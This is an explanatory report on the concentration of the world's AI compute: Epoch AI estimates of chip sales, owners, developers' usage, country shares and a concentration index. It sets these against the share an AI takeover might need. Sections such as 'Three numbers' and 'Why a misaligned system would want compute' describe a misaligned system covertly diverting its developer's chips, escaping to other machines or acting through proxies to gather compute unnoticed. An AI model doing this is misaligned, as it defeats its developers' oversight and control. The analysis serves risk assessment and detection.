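# How concentrated the world's AI compute is, and what share an AI takeover would need

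## What AI compute is and what a decisive advantage would be

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. A few companies own most of these chips, and a few developers use a large share of them. People who study AI risk care about this concentration because any AI system needs chips to run, including one that works against the people who built it. Nobody knows how much of the world's compute such a system would need to become unstoppable, or whether anyone would notice it gathering that much.

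### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Almost all of this combining is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers together and adding up the results. An ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions, while an AI chip is built to do thousands of these multiplications at once, at the expense of most other abilities. Google's first AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), ran trained models 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and with 80 times the energy efficiency, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same sort of work.

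Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, the developer gives a model examples or tasks and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its results. A big training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a file of parameters. Inference means running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to compute an answer. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step taken by an AI agent, a model that works through a long task on its own. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference rises with each user and each copy of the model it runs.

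Developers also run experiments, a third use of compute that outsiders tend to forget. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the chips, money and data going into AI. Its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a named model as the last step in a long and expensive exploration, most of it experiments at various scales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that research and training together took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and inference took the other half. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a developer can move chips between serving customers and running experiments.

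### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is close to useless. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the rule for the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

"8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits. This is coarse, but accurate enough for most inference and for much of the training at the leading laboratories. The H100's peak in this format is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and about 1.5 of them equal one H100e, according to You, Somala and Edelman (2025)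 in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

The world stock, meaning all AI compute sold and still usable, was about 40 million H100e in mid-2026. One percent of it, about 400,000 H100e, is a convenient reference share. An actor could hold that much as 400,000 H100s, roughly 175,000 TPUv7s or 600,000 Trainium2s.

The unit's weakness is that it is based on theoretical peak speed. When a model writes text, the chip has to keep fetching parameters from memory, so a fast chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Large models also run across many chips, which have to exchange results. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore proposed an index that combines raw speed with memory and communication between chips. The choice of measure makes a large difference to estimated growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's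 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

Those two growth rates allow a rough correction. If nobody retired any chips that year, 1% of the world stock consisting only of the newest chips would provide about 1.3% of the world's capacity for running agents. The same 1% consisting only of older chips would provide a little under 0.6%. Equal shares in H100e can therefore differ in capacity by a factor of about two, depending on the age of the hardware. That imprecision is tolerable for rough questions, and the chip counts are no more precise, because most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals also span a factor of about two.

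### Sold, installed, owned and used

A company's compute can be measured in several ways, such as by what it owns or what it uses, and the results can differ widely. Nvidia sold the chips in Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis. SpaceX installed and owns them, and Anthropic has rented the whole site since May 2026. Colossus 1 is therefore correctly listed under SpaceX in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users.

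Compute sold is the easiest to estimate, but chip makers seldom publish unit counts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models and divides by an estimated price for each. The one good check on this method is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped three million chips of its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, outside China by October 2025. Epoch's method gave 2.54 million, about 15% too low. The estimates don't subtract chips that have worn out, but a chip probably lasts three to six years, and sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

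A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chip can then spend weeks or months in assembly, in storage or in a data center hall that still lacks power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it had cut this to weeks. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation for months after buyers had received them.

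This lag substantially reduces the compute available for use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go live, or about 12 million if they take two. Only the running chips, called operational compute, can run an AI system. An actor with 1% of the chips sold, all of them running, would have had between 1.25% and 1.7% of operational compute at that date.

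Ownership of AI chips is loosely defined, and the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal tests, since a joint venture or outside investors may own part of a data center that everyone associates with one technology company. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company remains the owner of record. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google DeepMind is part of a company that owns a huge fleet of chips, but it has to share them with Google's cloud customers and other products. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't reveal who is using it either, because many large systems serve remote users.

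Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts chips as "used" by a developer if they are at its disposal, even if they stand idle. Some cases are unclear. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and OpenAI may have no power to switch those chips to research. That power to redirect chips is what matters for a takeover, and none of the four measures matches it exactly. If a misaligned model secretly turned part of Colossus 1 to its own purposes, none of them would show it, because the chips would still be counted as sold by Nvidia, owned by SpaceX and rented by Anthropic.

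### What a decisive advantage is

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shaped much of the later debate. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Whoever held such a lead could dominate everyone else, however the others responded.

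The bar for a decisive advantage is high, and even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence may not have been enough to meet it. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and it could arguably have used them to dominate the world by striking Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. But this might have failed, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing an enormous part of its territory and army to Germany.

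The compute needed for a decisive advantage depends on the holder's situation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI system that wrecked civilization and perished along with it would never have held a decisive advantage, so doing terrible harm could take much less compute than domination.

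### Why a misaligned system would want compute

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, though it need not be hostile. For example, a system rewarded for finishing tasks might come to pursue that goal by any means, including ones its developers would have forbidden. Developers can correct such a system if it is weak, but they may be unable to if it is far more capable than they are. Bostrom argues that what happens to humanity would then depend on the system's goals, and he compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

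Compute matters here because the system needs it to do any work. A model's file is easy to copy, but each copy needs chips for as long as it runs, so the number of copies working at once depends on the chips available. More chips would let the system put more copies to work on planning, persuasion, hacking or earning money. They would also let it run experiments, including on how to build better AI, and further train itself or a successor. As a rough guide, Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023). At that rate, the reference share of 400,000 H100e could support ten or more.

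*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares compute to oil and steel in earlier wars, rather than treating it as only one input to AI on a level with talent and data, as some people do. It adds that compute may in time become directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor. This is close to true for an AI system acting on its own account, because its talent is inference and more chips therefore mean more talent. A human laboratory also needs people, so for it the claim is still partly a forecast. Chips cannot directly supply anything outside the data center, such as factories, soldiers, legal standing and people's trust. Bostrom's definition includes technological "and other" advantages, so a system rich in compute would still have to convert some of it into these things.

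### Three numbers

Whether a misaligned system could gain a decisive advantage through compute, and whether anyone would notice in advance, depends on how three shares of the world's compute compare. The held share is what some actor, usually an AI developer, can already use. The needed share is what a takeover would require. The unnoticed share is the most that someone could hold without others finding out.

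If a takeover needed a smaller share of compute than one developer holds, a misaligned system inside that developer would not have to buy, steal or build anything. It would only have to divert enough of the developer's chips to its own ends while the developer believed they were doing their assigned work. There would be no new chip orders or power lines for outsiders to notice, and any evidence would be in the developer's own logs. The developer's share is only an upper limit on what the system could use, because customers would complain and researchers would notice missing results long before it had diverted all of it.

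If the share of compute needed for a takeover is smaller than the share that could go unnoticed, the system would not even need a large developer as its host. It could escape to machines elsewhere, or work through people and companies acting for it, and collect enough compute where nobody was looking. In either case, the loss of control could come early, before the system or its developer looked especially powerful, and without any observable sign in sales, prices, power use, satellite images, bills or logs.

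If the needed share is larger than both, a takeover by this route has to pass through a stage that other people can see. That would give them only limited warning, because a developer that trusts its system may openly keep buying chips for it, and to outsiders this would look like a successful business growing.

Some of these three numbers can be estimated better than others. Financial reports and disclosures of electric power give a fair idea of the held share. The unnoticed share depends on things people can at least measure, such as how much electricity a hidden site would draw. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so estimates of the needed share must rest on argument and analogy. Writers disagree even about whether it is a fixed amount of compute or a proportion of what the defenders have.

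That disagreement matters because the world's stock of AI compute is growing so quickly. It roughly tripled in 2025, so a cluster that made up 1% of the stock at the start of the year and stayed the same size made up about a third of 1% at the end. If a takeover needs a fixed amount of compute, the share it needs shrinks as the stock grows, and a developer that merely keeps pace with the industry will eventually have enough. If it needs a fixed proportion of what the defenders have, growth that reaches everyone equally doesn't bring any developer closer to having enough.

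## Who owns the world's AI compute

Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI. Companies rarely publish how many chips they hold, so Epoch estimates the number of chips from what chip makers earn and then divides them among the likely buyers.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

AI compute can be estimated from chip revenue. Nvidia's sales of the B300, its leading chip in late 2025, were worth about $23 billion in the third quarter of that year. At roughly $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips, the figure given in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. One B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so those chips equal almost 1.4 million H100e.

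The price per chip is an informed guess. For the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), Nvidia's chief executive gave totals of four million chips and $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per chip. For the B300, Epoch AI has only analysts' and press reports, and it allows for a range of $38,000 to $49,000.

Other makers disclose less than Nvidia. Google doesn't report how many TPUs it gets, but it buys them through Broadcom, a chip designer that reports its AI revenue. Epoch estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's part of that revenue by an estimated price per chip, based on manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed one useful figure for its Trainium2 chip, and Epoch relies on outside analysts for Huawei. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in its Trainium numbers.

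Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers (usually about half) but not how much each one buys, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead and found that Microsoft had bought 485,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch averages such figures and divides by 0.88, because data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. By this method, Microsoft's share of data center sales is 21%.

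Epoch checks its estimates against companies' capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch found this implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta but said that the vast majority went on equipment rather than buildings, so Epoch estimates its share of Nvidia's AI chips at 7% to 8% for 2025.

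Large buyers also pay less per chip, so a given share of revenue buys them a slightly larger share of the chips. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the correction is:

chips per dollar, compared with the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than their revenue share suggests. Microsoft's 21% of the B300s sold that quarter is about 114,000 chips, or nearly 120,000 after this correction. That is about 300,000 H100e, or three quarters of the reference share.

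Epoch uses different methods for some owners. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, it estimates the capacity of the company's two data centers near Memphis. For CoreWeave, it starts with the electric power the company reports, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch divides the power added each quarter by the power needed per chip for the models then on sale, from about 1,470 watts for an H100 with its share of the server to about 2,260 for a B300. This gives 781,000 H100e in operation, and chips awaiting installation bring the total to 852,000. At typical rental prices, this fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

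Custom chips are easier to assign to an owner, because until 2026 Google and Amazon kept the ones they designed. Epoch assigns Huawei's chips, and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, to Chinese companies as a group.

The total for the five hyperscalers is more certain than the split among them, because Nvidia's own statements constrain the total. The 2025 split depends on analysts' figures, mostly from 2024, and on adjustments Epoch made by judgment.

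### The owners at the end of 2025

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Google held around 5 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's total, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google's lead therefore comes from its own chips, and it buys fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft does. Epoch AI added up the holdings of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle each quarter and found that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

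The next largest owners were much smaller. CoreWeave had about 4% of the world's AI compute and xAI about 3%. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips.

That leaves about 17%, and nobody has a full list of who owns it. Much of it probably belongs to the dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. National projects outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", supplied about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, but companies own most of the chips in these projects too. Research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips hold the rest. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, a little under 1% of the stock at that time. The unlisted 17% could include many owners of that size.

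Epoch calculated these shares before finalizing its owner figures for early 2026, and the partial evidence for 2026 is mixed. Nvidia said its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, which would lower the five companies' share. But Google's supply has grown quickly. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of recent findings.

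Google no longer owns all of those TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom plans to supply it with a gigawatt of them during 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, which would be about 1.4 million H100e, or three and a half times the reference share. Anthropic, which rented nearly all its compute in 2025, would then be among the larger owners.

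### The split by country

American companies also build data centers abroad, so knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to know where they are. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through final packaging in Taiwan, so most cross a border on the way to their buyer. Epoch uses customs records to follow these shipments and adds the chips that China makes for itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

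China's share is larger when counted by number of chips, at about 18%. If both figures are right, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Export controls have kept the fastest American chips out of China, at least officially, and Huawei's chips are slower.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States' share at about 75% and China's at about 15%, by adding up the performance of 500 machines described in public reports. The three estimates are close, but they measure different things, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

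| Method | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | Compute by the home country of its owner | at least 78% | just over 5% |
| Customs records, since 2022 | Compute by the country it landed in | 72% | about 10% |
| 500 supercomputers, early 2025 | Performance of known machines by location | about 75% | about 15% |

The American figure in the first row is the total for the five hyperscalers plus CoreWeave and xAI. It is higher than the customs figure partly because these companies keep some of their chips abroad.

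The two lower figures for China differ partly because of smuggling, which the owner data don't include. Adding Epoch's separate estimate of smuggled chips to the official 5% would give China between 7% and 13%.

The supercomputer figures are the least representative, since the 500 machines made up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Such a list includes only machines that someone has written about. The Federal Reserve (2026), using similar data from Epoch, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little. But the hyperscalers don't announce every cluster either, and each American machine missing from the list makes China's share look larger than it is. The supercomputer figures are also older, dating from just before the United States stopped sales of the H20, then Nvidia's main chip for China.

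The customs figures are probably the most useful guide to what governments could do in a takeover. A government can inspect or switch off machines on its own territory, whoever owns them, but has far less power over machines abroad.

### How fast the stock is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI found that AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it reported 2.5-fold growth (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Both figures are trends in the compute sold each quarter, but the first starts in 2022 and so includes the surge after ChatGPT, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold in a year. The second starts in 2024, which makes it the better guide to current growth. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though this may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

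There is no published total for mid-2026, but the trend gives a fair estimate. Chip makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, they would have been 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, 7.1 million in the second and 9 million in the third.

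| Date | World stock, million H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | Sum of quarterly sales, Nvidia and Google only |
| End of 2024 | 7 | Sum of quarterly sales, all tracked makers |
| End of 2025 | 20 | Epoch AI's total |
| End of June 2026 | 33 | Projected from the trend |
| End of September 2026 | 42 | Projected from the trend |

The reference share of 400,000 H100e is based on a round total of 40 million, which is therefore somewhat high for June and about right for early September. That share would be 1.2% of the projected stock in June and about 0.8% in December. These differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the sales data.

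The projection could be too high or too low, but probably not by enough to matter here. If quarterly sales hadn't grown after 2025, the stock would have reached 29 million by the end of June. If sales had kept growing at the older, faster rate, it would have reached 34 million.

### A concentration index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the owners' percentage shares. A market with a single owner would score 10,000, and one with a hundred equal owners would score 100. Squaring the shares gives large owners most of the weight.

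Google's 25% contributes 625 points (25 squared). The other four hyperscalers share 46%, and how they divide it hardly affects the total. Epoch's percentages for Nvidia chips, with AMD's chips and Amazon's own added, suggest roughly 16% for Microsoft, 13% for Amazon, 12% for Meta and 5% for Oracle. The squares of these shares add up to 594. An equal split would give 529, and a lopsided one (22, 12, 7 and 5) would give 702.

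| Owner | Share, end of 2025 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 46% together | about 594 |
| Chinese companies | 5% together | 5 to 25 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 16 |
| xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Everyone else | 17% together | under 70 |

The index comes to about 1,300, which is what eight owners of equal size would produce. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. By that standard, the ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated, even though five companies own 71% of it.

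But the guidelines are for judging whether a few sellers could charge too much, and eight equal competitors usually can't. A takeover depends on whether any single holder has enough compute, so the largest shares are more informative than the index. Epoch estimates that seven companies each own more than 1% of the world's compute, and that Google owns about 25%.

The index also rests on the assumption that a chip's owner decides what it does, which is often untrue of rented chips and of shared fleets like Google's. A misaligned system in Google's AI laboratory would have only the compute the laboratory could assign to it, not the company's whole 25%, unless it also gained control of the software that schedules work across the fleet.

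If we count each country as the holder of the compute on its territory, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between 5,300 and 5,600, with 5,184 points (72 squared) coming from the American share of 72%. Ownership is moderately concentrated among companies, but most of those chips are under the US government's jurisdiction.

The index also would not help detect a new holder. An unknown actor that acquired 1% of the world's compute would add one point to it, and a system that diverted the same amount from inside Google would add nothing.

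### Where the estimates could be wrong

Epoch counts the hyperscalers' chips as soon as Nvidia books the sale, but for xAI it mostly counts chips that are already running. Because chips take time to install, this makes xAI look somewhat smaller relative to the hyperscalers than it is. Epoch's figures also leave out unsold stock. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

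Retired chips add little error to estimates of the world's stock. The chips that Nvidia and Google sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e. If they were all already out of use, an estimate of 40 million H100e would be 4% too high.

The chips missing from the owner data may matter a little more. The data exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and counting these would raise the hyperscalers' share. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of them. The data also exclude gaming processors, which can run smaller models. Millions of people own these, so counting them would lower the hyperscalers' share.

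The most serious source of error for this subject is probably the unit, H100e. Epoch AI notes that it is most accurate for training, while a misaligned system running many copies of itself would mostly be doing inference. Nvidia's H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 H100e because Nvidia cut its calculating speed to satisfy export controls, but it fetches data from memory slightly faster than an H100. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, nearly all to China. They count as about 224,000 H100e, or 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. For work limited by memory speed, they could do at least as much as 1.5 million H100s. The ownership figures may therefore understate how many AI workers China's chips could run, perhaps by a lot.

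### The makers are fewer than the owners

Chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Voronoi attributes 65.5% of the compute sold in the last quarter of 2025 to Nvidia, most of the rest to Google, and much smaller shares to AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The same concentration index is about 4,800 for designers, compared with 1,300 for owners.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Four of these five designers depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their chips. The exception, Huawei, supplied about 3% of that quarter's compute. According to Epoch AI's data on chip components, TSMC prints the circuits and does the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. If TSMC made the other 97%, the index for manufacturing would be above 9,400. The memory comes almost entirely from three companies, two South Korean and one American.

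About two thirds of TSMC's revenue still comes from products other than AI chips, according to Morgan's *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026). But CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) identifies chip production as a binding limit on the growth of AI compute in 2026, and new factories take years to build. While the shortage lasts, anyone who wants another 400,000 H100e of new chips has to get them ahead of some other buyer.

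## Who uses the compute, and how much sits at single sites

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025 but owned almost none of it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had access to less than a third of Google's chips. A misaligned system would start on the chips its developer uses, even if another company owns them.

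### What the five largest developers use

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers use for research, training and inference. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with other products. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was still the only user of SpaceX's two data centers near Memphis at the end of 2025.

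| Developer, December 2025 | H100e used (90% range), millions | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
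| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| All five | 6.13 | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The last two columns assume that new chips take one quarter and two quarters, respectively, to install.

DeepMind's range contains all of OpenAI's, so either could have been ahead. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 600,000 H100e, or 3% of the stock at that date. Epoch AI doesn't yet cover Chinese developers, but all Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the stock, so a single Chinese developer could hardly have had more than Meta's laboratory unless it rented compute abroad or used smuggled chips.

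### From electric power and spending to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over time, measured in electric power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025.

Epoch AI converts these gigawatts into H100e much as it does for CoreWeave, but the result depends on which chips OpenAI rents. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, roughly 1.4 times as much as an H100, and is 2.5 times as fast. So 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. OpenAI rents on long contracts and keeps its old chips as it adds new ones, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, which gives 1.74 million H100e.

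The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatt figure covers only the computing equipment (IT power), as technology companies' figures usually do. If it also includes cooling and other overheads, OpenAI's compute was up to 30% smaller than estimated. Epoch gives this a 10% chance.

Spending offers a separate check:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

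At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year, enough to rent about 209,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and the same method gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of that year, 6% below the estimate based on power. This agreement is good evidence for both estimates, because the two methods have little in common. But some of it is probably luck, since the two estimates for the end of 2024 were much further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000.

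Anthropic's 2025 figure has weaker support because it starts from a competitor's estimate. OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in making its rival look small, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt, and Epoch's average for the whole fleet is 865 H100e per megawatt. Spending suggests a bigger gap between the two companies, since Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025 but had about 75% as much power, according to the memo. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. Evidence from its data centers supports a total of around a million H100e. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e, another in Mississippi that is probably also for Anthropic had about 200,000, and Anthropic also rents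 many Nvidia and Google chips.

The DeepMind estimate depends on how Google divides its fleet. Perhaps 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running. Google's chief financial officer said around half of the company's AI compute served the cloud business in 2025. Some of that half counts as DeepMind's, because businesses use Google's Gemini models through the cloud. Epoch attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind, or 46% of the running fleet. Both percentages are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's share could be from a third to two thirds.

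Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but it also needs AI chips for the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch estimates that Meta's laboratory uses about half of the company's running chips, but calls this estimate "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable of the five because SpaceX stated its chip counts in the documents for its stock market listing.

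These totals exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips may add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total.

### Less than half, for now

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI drew on rougher versions of these figures to argue that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million H100e between them, or 20% to 30% of the total. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's compute, and if their laboratories used roughly half of that, they accounted for another 15% of the total.

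This claim holds even if chips took two quarters to install, but only narrowly. The table's 51% is a little too high because it doesn't account for Google and Meta also having fewer running chips to give their laboratories in that case. Correcting for this lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, which is 47% of 12 million. A modest error in the DeepMind or Meta figure would overturn the claim.

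The rest of the compute runs recommender systems, smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Much of this hardware could probably run a frontier developer's models too, but the developer would have to get access to it, and a lot of it is under long contracts.

The leading developers' share could grow quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Josh You's illustration supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates:

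share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

This result is very sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of growth in the world's AI compute to 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years if they still quadrupled their compute every year, but they would need more than seven if they only tripled it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their compute should grow somewhat faster than their spending, because chips get cheaper.

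But two companies can't outgrow the whole industry for long, because the larger their share, the closer their growth must come to the growth of chip production. Josh You estimates that sustaining fourfold growth after that point would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, and that investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. This would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

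### How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) predicted much of this concentration. It accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes vastly more capable than people by the end of 2027. Dean expected each of the two or three largest developers to have 15% to 20% of the world's compute by then, or 15 to 20 million H100e.

| End of year | Dean's world total, million H100e | Estimate from chip sales, million H100e |
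|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 (Nvidia and Google only) |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 53 (projected from the trend) |
| 2027 | 100 | not yet known |

Dean started from too high a total and assumed too little growth (2.25-fold a year). The forecast was about 10% too low for 2025 and will probably be about 25% too low for 2026. Even if the stock only doubles in 2027, it will pass 100 million.

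The predicted shares have been more accurate so far. Dean predicted that the leading developer would have 9% of the world's compute from July 2025 to February 2026, and OpenAI had 8.7% of the compute sold at the end of 2025. Dean's starting estimate for OpenAI, 5% of the world's compute in late 2024, was also about right, because Dean overestimated both OpenAI's chips and everyone else's. The starting estimate for Anthropic was too high, at 4% rather than 3%.

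It is less clear whether any developer will reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for that year. If this means 12 gigawatts, and chips' work per watt keeps rising at the recent rate, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100e. The world would have about 130 million if its stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, so OpenAI's share would be about 15%. This estimate is rough and relies on OpenAI's own plans, but the low end of Dean's range seems achievable.

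Dean's forecast that Google would devote 90% of its compute to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027 looks more doubtful. Google has been renting chips to competitors, including Anthropic, and it expected just over half of its AI compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Unless Google and Meta both shift much more of their compute to developing advanced AI, the five developers are unlikely to reach the combined 65% of world compute that Dean projects.

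### How much one site holds

A developer's chips are spread over many sites, and each of the largest sites now holds more than the reference share. Epoch AI's count for July 2026 covered more than 60 large data centers, in operation or under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

Those two figures are inconsistent. If 12 million H100e were 27% of the world's deployed compute, the total would have been 44 million, but chip makers had sold only about 33 million by the end of June.

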